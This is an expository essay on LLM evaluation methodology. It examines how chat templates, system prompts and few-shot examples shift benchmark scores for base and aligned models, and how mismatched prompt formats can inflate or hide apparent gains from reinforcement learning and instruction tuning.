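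All seven models scored higher with the template. Zephyr-7B-beta gained the most, 39 points, but was still the weakest of the seven. The 95% confidence intervals ranged from about ±2.75 to ±4.25 points, so sampling error can't explain a gain of that size. But the runs with a template also included the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." for every model that accepts one, and the runs without a template apparently didn't, so for those models the comparison measures the combined effect of the template and the system prompt. Furman doubted that the effect would carry over to all other benchmarks.

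The chat template's effect carries over to competition mathematics, at least for models that write long solutions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared three prompt settings, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per problem, and found that instruction-tuned reasoning models did worst with no template. Small format effects are hard to detect on these tests. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and scores on such small sets varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, so the paper averaged ten runs on AIME.

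Westerhoff and colleagues got the opposite result. Before choosing a prompt for their main experiments, they tested each model on 200 maths questions with and without the template. Both prompts used the same wording, which asked for a boxed answer and nothing else, gave one solved example ("What is 1+1?"), and then posed the question. All six models are instruction-tuned, so unfamiliarity with chat prompts can't explain their losses. The table's first two score columns show these results. The last two come from a larger test on 10,000 questions, in which the templated prompt presented the solved example as an earlier exchange between user and model.

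| Model | 200 questions, no template | 200 questions, template, example inside the user's message | 10,000 questions, no template | 10,000 questions, template, example as an earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
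| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

All six models scored lower on the 200 questions with the template. At 40% accuracy the standard error is about 3.5 points, so by Wang's rule of thumb a difference must be at least roughly 7 points to be significant. The losses of 0.5 and 2.0 points are well below that threshold, and Qwen2.5-7B's loss of 7.5 points is just above it. The other three losses, of 15.5, 18 and 39 points, are far too large to be due to chance.

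The template lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 39 points when the solved example was inside the user's message, but raised it by 16.6 points on the larger test, where the example was an earlier exchange. Llama-3.2-3B's 18-point loss also shrank to almost nothing on the larger test. The wording of the request and the grading program changed along with the layout of the example. Still, Qwen3-32B got its best result with the template, so the template is not harmful in itself.

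### A dispute over a leaderboard

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, at first ran all models the same way. When winddude asked about the procedure in *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, the reply was that chat models got no special treatment, to keep the results as reproducible as possible. A follow-up comment objected that this left out the role tags used in the models' training and might be unfair. The staff acknowledged this as a known limitation.

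By September 2024 the leaderboard could apply templates, which brought the opposite complaint. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll reported that a Qwen2.5-7B variant scored much worse when the leaderboard ran it again with its template, and asked to have the change undone. A staff member replied that the model came with a template, so testing it that way matched its intended use. But the ranking showed only the most recent run, with or without a template, and the staff planned to list the two kinds of run separately.

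The thread gives no scores, so the size of the drop is unknown. The model's name suggests that it was a merge, which combines the weights of several trained models. If those models had learned different templates, the merged model may not respond well to any of them, but this is a guess.

In another case, pankajmathur asked in *Updated "use_chat_template" to false* for a model to be tested without its template, and the staff accepted the change. Such requests are reasonable individually, but if people who want a model to rank well can pick the format, the ranking shows the better of two scores for an aligned model and the only score for a base model with no template. This favors the aligned model even if the template makes no difference on average. If both of its scores have a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, taking the higher one adds about 0.6 points.

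*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes the same problem. It used lm-evaluation-harness, mostly with five solved examples, and found that some instruction-tuned models occasionally did better on particular tasks without a chat template. It attributes this to differences in models' instruction-following abilities and in tasks' sensitivity to format. This explanation is too general to predict which tasks would be affected.

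### Why the direction changes

Much of the disagreement makes sense if the template's main effect is to make an aligned model reply like an assistant. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models refer to themselves, supports this idea with a different kind of evidence. It finds that the template switches on this self-reference, and that pushing the network's internal activity along a particular direction reproduces the effect.

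Replying like an assistant helps on IFEval because a program checks the whole output, so the model has to write one complete reply and then stop. Without the template, it may write a good reply and then go on to write another user request, which can exceed a word limit or break a rule against commas.

The chat template is a handicap on the maths test of Westerhoff and colleagues, because the answer has to appear within 50 tokens. Their plain prompt ends in "Answer:", which was followed by a box in the solved example, so another box is the obvious continuation. With the template, the example is inside the user's message and the model starts a new reply. Qwen3-32B presumably started to explain, ran out of tokens and got no credit.

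Other results from the same models fit this account. Even without the template, Qwen3-32B left out the box on 75% of the hardest questions and scored 5.6% on them. Increasing the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens raised that score to 37.0%. A test with the shorter limit therefore largely measures how soon the model states its answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed over 600 times as many tokens as the shorter limit, so a model could explain first without lowering its score.

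The template's effect also depends on whether the prompt includes a solved example. On 141 easy competition problems, the template lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 39.7% to 9.9% without a solved example, but only from 73.8% to 71.6% with one. The example showed the model what kind of reply the test required, so the template interfered less. The template helped Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of school arithmetic problems. When prompted in plain text, the model ignored the request for a bare answer and ran out of tokens, but with the template it answered.

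Log-likelihood scoring doesn't let a model explain its answer, so templates probably do relatively badly there. This may partly account for the complaints about multiple-choice rankings. The evidence is weak, though, because neither Etherll nor *Gaperon* reports which scores fell.

The aligned model's format effect, S(A,c) − S(A,p), can be positive or negative. Developers usually test aligned models with no solved examples and a generous length limit, the conditions under which the template helped. Removing the template from the aligned Gemma 3 or Olmo 3 models would therefore probably lower their published scores. If both the base and aligned models are given a short completion-style test, the template will probably lower the aligned model's score.

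### System prompts that assign a role

A system prompt can assign a role ("You are a lawyer") or prescribe the form of the answer ("Reply with one letter"). *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on such instructions, finds many reports of better performance, but also studies with no measurable effect and some with worse performance. Separating role instructions from format instructions makes these mixed results easier to understand.

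The largest controlled test of roles in prompts found no benefit. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested nine instruction-tuned models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. It used 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The prompt told the model either that it had the role or that it was talking to someone who did, and each version also had a variant beginning with "Imagine". The control prompt contained only the question.

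The team then fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the role and allows for differences between models. No role did significantly better than the control. Most made no significant difference, and a few, such as "ecologist" for Mistral-7B, lowered accuracy. None of the 162 roles significantly changed accuracy for two of the Qwen2.5 models, while more roles lowered accuracy for the larger Llama 3 model than for the smaller one. Telling the model whom it was talking to led to slightly higher accuracy than telling it who it was.

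This is a fairly strong null result. If the comparisons were independent, about four of 162 roles with no effect should beat the control by chance at the 5% level. None did, though the comparisons aren't quite independent because they share a control. The standard error of one score on 2,410 questions is about 1 point, so the test could miss a one-point gain for a single model but would be very unlikely to miss a five-point gain.

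Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role separately for each question would raise accuracy a good deal. But none of their methods could reliably identify that role in advance, and many did no better than picking at random. The apparent gain may be luck alone. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly under each of ten roles, and the outcomes are independent, it will answer correctly under at least one role 97% of the time.

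Roles do still change behaviour. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested seven models with 162 personas, and used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control for ordinary sensitivity to wording. On all five datasets, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. This is compatible with the null result on accuracy, because a few roles that lower accuracy can widen the range even if no role improves on having none. Some of the questions were also about beliefs and values, where a persona would be expected to matter more.

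The evidence that adding a role to the prompt can lower scores has held up better than the evidence that it raises them. *Principled Personas* (2025) finds that expert roles often help or make no difference and occasionally hurt. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered scores, even for the largest models it tested. Its countermeasures made the most capable models more robust but often failed for smaller ones. Adding a role to a benchmark prompt therefore risks lowering the score, and the benefit on factual questions is doubtful.

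### System prompts that change how a model responds

A system prompt can have a much larger effect when it gets the model to answer in a form the scoring program can read. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, an aligned model, on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments for the model to classify. The model was given zero, two or four solved examples, with or without a system prompt.

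With no system prompt and no examples, almost none of the replies were valid answers. Adding examples helped considerably. With the system prompt, nearly all replies were valid even without examples, and accuracy stayed about the same however many examples the prompt had. In this test the system prompt served the same purpose that solved examples usually serve for a base model. Comparing only the two conditions without examples would show a huge effect on the score, but would not show that the system prompt had made the model better at judging comments.

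When a model already answers in a readable form, the system prompt seems to have little effect on accuracy. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) examined why models score differently in chatbot products than through the programming interface testers normally use. The study added an approximation of the products' system prompts to the interface tests. Across 45 pairs of system and benchmark, the average size of the difference in accuracy fell from 6.5 points to 6.4, a change well within chance.

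The added prompt did make answers less repeatable. On a second run, models gave the same answer to 95.4% of questions, compared with 97.2% without the prompt and 94.8% in the chatbots. The added prompt only approximates the real ones and may lack whatever part of them affects accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the real prompts are harmless. The result also concerns the average distance between two scores, which could stay the same even if a system prompt raised some scores and lowered others.

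On safety tests, a system prompt can change a score by making the model more or less willing to answer. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no system prompt. The prompts covered eight kinds of instruction, including one to put answering first, at three levels of clarity with three wordings each. In signal detection terms, the main finding is that system prompts affect response bias, a model's general tendency to refuse, more than discriminability, how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

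Here is an invented example of the difference. A model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. A stricter system prompt raises the two rates to 80% and 24%. The usual measure of discriminability is

d′ = z(refusal rate for harmful requests) − z(refusal rate for harmless requests)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. It is about 1.5 before and after the change, so the model has become no better at telling the two kinds apart. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would still show a gain of 20 points, and one made up only of harmless requests a loss of 14.

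The same can happen on ordinary benchmarks where a model may decline to answer. A system prompt that discourages guessing will lower the score if a blank counts as wrong, and may raise it if wrong answers carry a penalty, even though the model's knowledge is unchanged.

### What a system prompt can mean for a base model

Zheng and colleagues argue that system prompts are worth studying even in models without instruction training, because products place them before every request. All nine of their models had instruction training, so their null result is not evidence about base models.

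A base model has not learned that one part of the prompt has authority over the rest. If a tester puts "You are a helpful assistant." above the problem about the rolls, the sentence is just the first line of a document. It may make the continuation more likely to resemble a chatbot transcript, or it may make no difference if several solved problems come in between. A base model trained on instruction data late in pretraining, such as Olmo 3's, may respond to the line somewhat more as an aligned model does.

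A line that describes the document, such as "The following are exam questions with correct answers," can help a base model because it makes correct answers a more plausible continuation. An instruction, by contrast, works only to the extent that the model's training text contained instructions followed by compliance.

A tester who wants to treat both models alike can therefore give them the same prompt, but it will work as an instruction for the aligned model and as context for the base model. Alternatively, the tester can give each model a different prompt that serves the same purpose.

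## What happens when a base model is given a chat template

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba pretrained for mathematics, on the MATH500 competition problems. The model solved 69.0% of them when the prompt was just the question, but none when the question was placed in one widely used chat template. Some other base models answer questions more often with a template than without one. The difference probably comes from the models' pretraining data.

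### Unfamiliar markers and familiar words

A language model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token appears in the text. If a role marker never appears, its vector stays close to its random starting values, and a chat prompt gives the later layers several vectors they have not learned to use. These vectors may have little effect, like a few stray characters, or they may disrupt how the model processes everything after them.

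A base model will hardly ever write an end-of-turn marker that was missing from its pretraining data, because pretraining lowers the probability of any token that never appears as the next token. The model may therefore keep generating text after a correct solution until it reaches the length limit.

Templates made of ordinary words avoid the first difficulty. A base model's training data includes many interviews and forum threads in which a name and a colon introduce each speaker, so the model can continue text containing "User:" and "Assistant:" as a transcript. A recent base model's training data probably also includes some of the many chatbot conversations now copied onto web pages, even if its developers added no chat data on purpose.

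### Chat data in pretraining

Some developers add such data on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did. Liu and colleagues cite the Qwen team's report that pretraining for Qwen2.5-Math included question-and-answer pairs from the data for chat models. They suspect the team joined each question directly to its answer, with no markers in between, but couldn't confirm this.

If they are right, the model has already had something very close to instruction training. For a question q followed by an answer a, pretraining raises

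log p(q, a) = log p(q) + log p(a | q)

The last term is the log-probability of the answer given the question. Ordinary instruction training on the same pair would raise the same term. The main difference is that here the model learns to answer a bare question instead of one inside a template.

Such a model isn't strictly a base model, because it has learned to do more than continue documents. This affects the score gap whatever prompt is used. If a developer moves a million question-and-answer pairs from the second stage into pretraining, the aligned model may be about as good as before, but the base model's score rises and the gap shrinks. A reader would correctly conclude that the second stage now teaches less, but this is only because pretraining now includes some of its data.

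### Which base models answer a bare question

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of presenting a question.

- The R1 template comes from DeepSeek, which used it to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model made directly from a base model. It is a paragraph of plain text about a user who asks a question and an assistant who thinks and then answers. It requests tags around the thinking and the answer, and it ends with "Assistant:" and an opening thinking tag.
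- The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's special turn markers. Its system prompt tells the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.
- The "no template" prompt contains the question and nothing else.

They first tested whether base models would answer questions at all. They gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six base models: three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge whether each reply was an attempt to answer the question. Wrong answers counted as attempts, but random or irrelevant text did not.

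The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted an answer more often with a template, and the R1 template worked best for them. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, attempting an answer to every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted an answer least often without a template, so Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model.

The rate on bare questions is an easy check to run on any base model whose pretraining data is secret. But it can't prove that the data contained chats, because a model trained on many textbooks with worked solutions might also learn that a solution follows a problem.

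### Scores under each prompt

Liu and colleagues next measured the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks. They allowed up to 3,000 tokens per answer and always took the most probable next token. They also ran the usual test for base models, a prompt with four solved examples. The averages below cover all five benchmarks. AMC is a set of problems from American school competitions.

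| Base model | Prompt | AMC | MATH500 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Four solved examples | 20.0 | 50.4 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 template | 9.6 | 21.2 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen template | 32.5 | 33.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No template | 43.4 | 61.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Four solved examples | 22.5 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
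| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen template | 38.6 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No template | 45.8 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

Each benchmark has equal weight in the average, including AIME with its 30 problems, so the averages have a standard error of about 2 points. By the earlier rule of thumb, a difference needs to be about 4 points to be significant. The bare question is clearly the best prompt for both models. For the larger model, the Qwen template's 2.7-point lead over the prompt with four examples could be chance. That lead also combines two opposite results, since the template was 16 points better on AMC and 11 points worse on MATH500.

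The format effect on the base model, S(B,c) − S(B,p), therefore depends heavily on which completion prompt the tester uses as p. For the 7-billion-parameter model and the Qwen template, the effect is +2.7 points if p is the prompt with four examples and −11.7 if p is the bare question. A tester who compared the template only with the four-example prompt would conclude that the template is harmless.

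The R1 template has no special role tokens, yet it hurt scores much more than the Qwen template, which has several. Unfamiliar tokens are therefore not a good explanation of these scores. The two templates also differ in their instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the role tokens.

The zero probably doesn't measure mathematical ability either. The smaller model solved 21.2% of MATH500 under the same R1 template, and a larger model of the same family is unlikely to be worse at math. The smaller model's score also shows that the grading program could read at least some answers given under this template. The larger model may have stopped answering, or the template's request for tags may have kept it from putting its answers in a box as it usually does. The benchmark scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

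Another experiment in the same paper fits the idea that question-and-answer text in pretraining makes a model do badly with this template. Liu and colleagues made two more versions of the base model Llama-3.2-3B by continuing its pretraining. They trained one on web pages about mathematics, and the other on the same pages and then on mathematics questions joined directly to their solutions, as they suspect the Qwen team did. They then trained all three models by reinforcement learning with the R1 template.

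| Llama-3.2-3B version | Average before reinforcement learning | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With mathematics pages | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With mathematics pages and joined questions and answers | 0.14 | 20.7 |

The starting scores presumably come from the R1 template too. If so, the version that had seen the most mathematics scored almost nothing under it, just as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, and then finished highest. Its starting score was a very poor guide to what it had learned. Liu and colleagues don't report its score on bare questions. A high score there would have strongly supported their explanation of Qwen's results.

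Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is another possible explanation. If Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH500 problems with their solutions, a bare question would match the memorised text more closely than a question inside a template. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists contamination as one reason to doubt many reported gains. Contamination and training on joined questions and answers could also act together, since both favour the bare question.

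### How the template changes the apparent gain from training

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. Reward increases when the model reasons better, and also when any other change helps it finish its answer in a form the program can read. If a template has disrupted a base model's usual way of answering, undoing that disruption will therefore look like progress even if the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

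Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately under each of the three prompts. With a suitable set of training questions, the model reached an average score of about 40% under all of them. The gains differed greatly because the model's scores before training varied greatly between prompts.

| Prompt in training and testing | Average before | Average after, approximately | Apparent gain |
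|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 40 | 32 |
| Qwen template | 24.2 | 40 | 16 |
| No template | 33.1 | 40 | 7 |

In the first row, the model's score rises fivefold after reinforcement learning, but most of that gain is a recovery of ability the model already shows when given a bare question. A paper that contained only this row could credit reinforcement learning with the full gain, and the comparison would look fair because, as in every row, the prompt is the same before and after training. Liu and colleagues describe the template as destroying the ability and training as rebuilding it, and they advise caution about claims of huge gains from reinforcement learning alone.

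Results with different training questions support the same conclusion. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled the average score, even though its problems are much easier than the test problems. Grade-school arithmetic could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities it already had. With the R1 template, which suited the model worst, the score levelled off lower when the training questions covered a narrow range than when they covered a broad one.

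Reinforcement learning can also teach a model more than format. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from it. R1-Zero correctly answered most of the questions that the base model got wrong, even though it gave badly formatted replies more often, so better formatting can't explain the improvement. Even the 7-point gain in the last row is measured against the base model's best prompt.

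### The base score moves more than the trained score

Liu and colleagues made the two Oat-Zero models from the Qwen2.5-Math base models by reinforcement learning with the Qwen template. Three research groups have published MATH500 scores for both the base models and Oat-Zero: Liu and colleagues; Hochlehnert and colleagues, who retested many reasoning models under a common procedure; and Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*. Yuan and colleagues used a long system prompt with instructions to analyse, explore and reassess before giving a solution. Their Oat-Zero scores apparently come from an earlier paper that used the same procedure.

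| Source and prompt for the base model | 7B base | 7B Oat-Zero | Gain | 1.5B base | 1.5B Oat-Zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen template | 50.6 | 80.0 | 29.4 | 33.0 | 74.2 | 41.2 |
| Same source, no template | 69.0 | 80.0 | 11.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 | 12.4 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, common procedure | 64.3 | 79.4 | 15.1 | 51.7 | 73.5 | 21.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, long system prompt | 37.2 | 78.0 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 73.0 | 28.6 |

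The trained models' scores vary by no more than 2 points between sources, while the base models' scores vary by 32 points for the larger model and 29 for the smaller one. The sources differ in sampling as well as prompts, since Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token and Yuan and colleagues sampled with some randomness. But these differences hardly affected Oat-Zero's scores. Whether its 7-billion-parameter version gained 11 points or 41 depends almost entirely on how the base model was tested.

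A model's scores can still depend on its prompt after training. Yuan and colleagues tested their own trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under several prompts. Over six benchmarks, it averaged 54.3% with the system prompt from its training, 45.3% with the Qwen template and 41.4% with no template. The difference between the last two conditions comes entirely from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. On the five mathematics benchmarks, these two conditions had almost the same average.

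On MATH500 alone, the trained model scored 77.4% with the Qwen template and 79.6% with no template, a difference of 2.2 points. The difference was 18.4 points for the base model that Liu and colleagues tested, so training had removed most of the penalty. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt with nearly the same wording as the R1 template, and the trained model scored 87.4% with it, although it was trained with a different template. The untrained model scored zero with the R1 template. The two groups used different settings, but the interaction between model and format is too large for that to explain.

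Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's base score on MMLU-Pro is a clear sign of a format problem. The model got 5.0%, where random guessing would get at least 10%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. After training with the method of Yuan and colleagues, it scored 36.1%. Part of that 31-point gain came from the model learning to name an option at all.

A common evaluation procedure doesn't prevent this. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested prompt format on nine models, all of which had been through further training. Their advice to use the right chat template is for instruction-tuned models, and for base models they only cite Liu and colleagues' finding that a bare prompt may work better. Their results table does include base models, and one score looks very odd. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose base model, scored 3.3% on MATH500, while its aligned version scored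 57.5%. The 7-billion-parameter base and aligned models scored 64.6% and 77.1%.

Instruction training appeared to add 54 points to the small model's score and 12.5 to the large one's. A small model may benefit more, but the small general model's base score was only 3.3%, compared with 51.7% for the mathematical model of the same size. This gap suggests that the general model often failed to give a readable answer, though confirming that would require reading its replies.

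### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning improved mathematical reasoning even when the reward contained little or no information about the right answer. In the post *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including some of these. They argue that most of the seven reported a score for the starting model well below what Qwen's developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when tested properly.

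They name several causes, including the sampling temperature (how much randomness the tester allows) and the length limit. The causes relevant here are unsuitable prompt formats and programs that fail to find the answer in a reply. They point out that if training mainly teaches a model to cope with the test's format, it hasn't given the model the new reasoning ability that people hope for.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the post by Baobao Algorithm Notes, attributes two of the seven low starting scores largely to format. In one paper, which rewarded a model for being confident, the starting model often didn't follow the answer format that the GSM8K test required. When it could put its answers in a box, it scored higher than the trained model. The other paper, which rewarded a related kind of self-certainty, tested the starting model without examples and with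 an unsuitable output format. The developers' few-shot score for that model was at least as high as the score after training.

Neither case proves that training achieved nothing. If only the starting model got the better format, the comparison again mixes two changes, this time in favour of the starting model. Chandak and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They say that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a base model's few-shot score isn't fully fair, but that a method claiming better reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. That is a sensible minimum for a method's usefulness, but it doesn't measure how much the method changed the model.

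In their post, Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, and they acknowledge that they are guessing at what went wrong in each paper. A better test might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the gains would remain. The results for Oat-Zero make that less likely, because its score barely moved while its base model's score changed by tens of points. But Oat-Zero is not one of the models in the seven papers, so this evidence is only indirect. Settling the question would require the trained weights, which the post asks researchers to release.

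The standard of comparison seems sound. Prabhu co-wrote both the post and the paper by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the paper's 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 isn't an independent check. Liu and colleagues, who worked on neither, got 61.6% with four examples in the prompt and 69.0% with only the question.

In one of the seven cases, format may matter more than the critics suggest. The paper reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Baobao Algorithm Notes gives a very low temperature as one reason for the poor starting score. But Liu and colleagues used the lowest possible temperature, and the same model still scored 61.8% on bare questions. With the Qwen template, it scored 33.0%, close to the paper's 36.0%. The template is therefore at least as good an explanation as the temperature. Measured from 61.8%, the rise would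 be about 12 points instead of 38.

The results in *Spurious Rewards*, the best known of the seven, are harder to explain. As quoted by Chandak and colleagues, the paper reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 28.8 points with correct rewards, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with rewards for format alone. The random and format rewards contain no information about the right answer, so most of the improvement must have come from ability the model already had. Learning to write a readable answer can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards worked better than format rewards. The paper also found that such rewards often did nothing for Llama and Olmo models, which would make sense if those models had less hidden ability to recover.

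### How a low base score can hide a loss

In all of these cases, the gains from training look too large. The same error can also hide an alignment tax. If the chat template lowers the base model's score, giving both models the chat prompt shifts the comparison in the aligned model's favor by the same amount. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 69.0 with the bare question as a completion prompt and 50.6 with the Qwen template, a drop of 18.4 points. An aligned model could therefore score 18 points below the base model's completion-prompt result and still appear slightly better than it.

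Liu and colleagues also tested two models that DeepSeek made by training the Qwen2.5-Math base models on long reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1. Whether these models beat their base models on MATH500 depended on how the base models were prompted. With at most 3,000 tokens per answer, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 60.1%, which is 9.5 points above its base model with the Qwen template but 8.9 points below the same base model with a bare question. The smaller version scored 52.2%, which is 19.2 points above its base model with the template and 9.6 points below it with a bare question. All four differences are well beyond sampling error.

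This loss has a harmless cause. DeepSeek's models write long solutions, and with a limit of 8,000 tokens the same two models scored 88.1% and 77.4%. Under the shorter limit, they still solved fewer problems than the base models could, but a tester who had put the base models in the Qwen template would have reported an improvement.

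## How few-shot examples change the comparison

Researchers usually give solved examples to the base model but not to the aligned one, which can widen or narrow the gap between their scores. In one experiment, eight examples raised an aligned Llama model's GSM8K score by 33 points. In another, three examples cut some reasoning models' accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 35%. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored higher with the question alone than with four examples.

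### What a solved example does

A solved example shows where an answer ends and what form it takes, such as the closing sentence "The final answer is 14." It also sets a style of reasoning, which may be one line of arithmetic or a page of checks. It can supply information about the task that is missing from the question, such as which of several reasonable labels the test's designers chose.

Few-shot examples that show the form of an answer and where it ends matter more to a base model, which has to infer both from the prompt. An aligned model can usually follow an instruction about the form, and it ends its turn without examples. A base model also needs the examples for the stopping rule to work, because a program can only cut the output at "Problem:" if the model reliably writes that word.

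Older evidence indicates that much of the benefit comes from the examples' form. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) placed solved common-sense questions before arithmetic problems. The examples helped substantially when both sets were multiple-choice, despite the difference in subject, but much less when the arithmetic problems needed a different type of answer.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing in recent aligned models. The prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but common testing programs for GSM8K take the last number in the output. Under that rule, models scored higher with eight examples than with none. The examples end with "So the answer is" and a number, so a model that copies this ending gives its answer as the last number. When the researchers replaced parts of the examples with "xxx", scores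 fell as they replaced more text, but examples that kept little besides "So the answer is" still helped.

When the team corrected the program so that it read the box, the advantage disappeared for most of the stronger models. With examples chosen by any of seven methods, they did about as well as with no examples, or slightly worse. Llama-3.2-1B, LLaMA-2-7B and the first Qwen-7B still gained a good deal. The program could now read their answers with or without examples, so the examples had probably given these weaker models reasoning steps they couldn't produce alone.

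Cheng and colleagues go further, and overstate their case, in arguing that strong models mostly ignore the examples. Replacing half of the examples' tokens with "XXX" rarely hurt the larger Qwen2.5 models, and attention maps show little weight on the examples. But Llama-3.1-8B got 92 GSM8K questions wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them, so the examples changed the outcome on 14% of the test's 1,319 questions, even though the total changed by only one.

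Short worked solutions in few-shot examples may help a base model by getting it to calculate before it answers, but they may hurt an aligned model by leading it to reason less than it otherwise would. Cheng and colleagues suspect this happened to Ministral-8B, which seemed to copy the examples' simplified reasoning.

Knowing the task matters most when the question is ambiguous. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested what models conclude from statements that allow exceptions, like "birds fly". Few-shot examples raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.7% and of Claude 3 Haiku by 25.1%, perhaps because they showed the models what kind of inference to make. Accuracy changed little for most of the best models and fell by 6.8% for Claude 3 Opus.

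### Readable answers and correct answers

A score on generated answers is the product of two rates:

S = r × a

Here r is the share of answers that the program can read, and a is the share of those answers that are correct. In this invented example, solved examples change r by very different amounts in the two models:

| Model and prompt | Readable (r) | Correct among readable (a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
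| Base, no examples | 50% | 70% | 35.0% |
| Base, with examples | 100% | 72% | 72.0% |
| Aligned, no examples | 98% | 80% | 78.4% |
| Aligned, with examples | 90% | 82% | 73.8% |

The examples raise *a* by 2 points in both models. But the base model's score rises by 37 points and the aligned model's falls by 4.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 43.4 points to 1.8. From the scores alone, a reader might conclude that alignment had damaged the ability to learn from examples.

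The split isn't perfect, because a model may produce readable answers mostly on the easier questions. In that case *a* can fall when *r* rises, even if the model reasons just as well. But reporting *r* takes almost no extra work, and without it a change in a few-shot score is hard to interpret.

### Two layouts for an aligned model

A tester who gives solved examples to an aligned model has to decide where to put them in the chat. All of them can go into one user message, followed by the test question. Or each problem can be a message from the user and each solution an earlier reply from the model. Here are the two layouts for the problem about the rolls with its two solved examples:

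| | One message | Separate turns |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages before the answer | 1 | 5 |
| Apparent writer of the two solutions | The user | The model |
| What ends each solution | A blank line | An end-of-turn marker |
| Last message before the answer | Three problems, two with solutions | One problem |

Putting few-shot examples in separate turns makes better use of what the aligned model has learned than putting them all in one message. Each earlier reply shows the form of an answer and the end-of-turn marker that should follow it. In lm-evaluation-harness's sample prompt for a multiple-choice test, the model's earlier turn contains only the letter B. In a single message, the solutions are only text supplied by the user.

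By default, lm-evaluation-harness puts few-shot examples in separate chat turns, but a setting combines them into one message. Two testers who both report "five examples, chat template" may therefore have run different tests.

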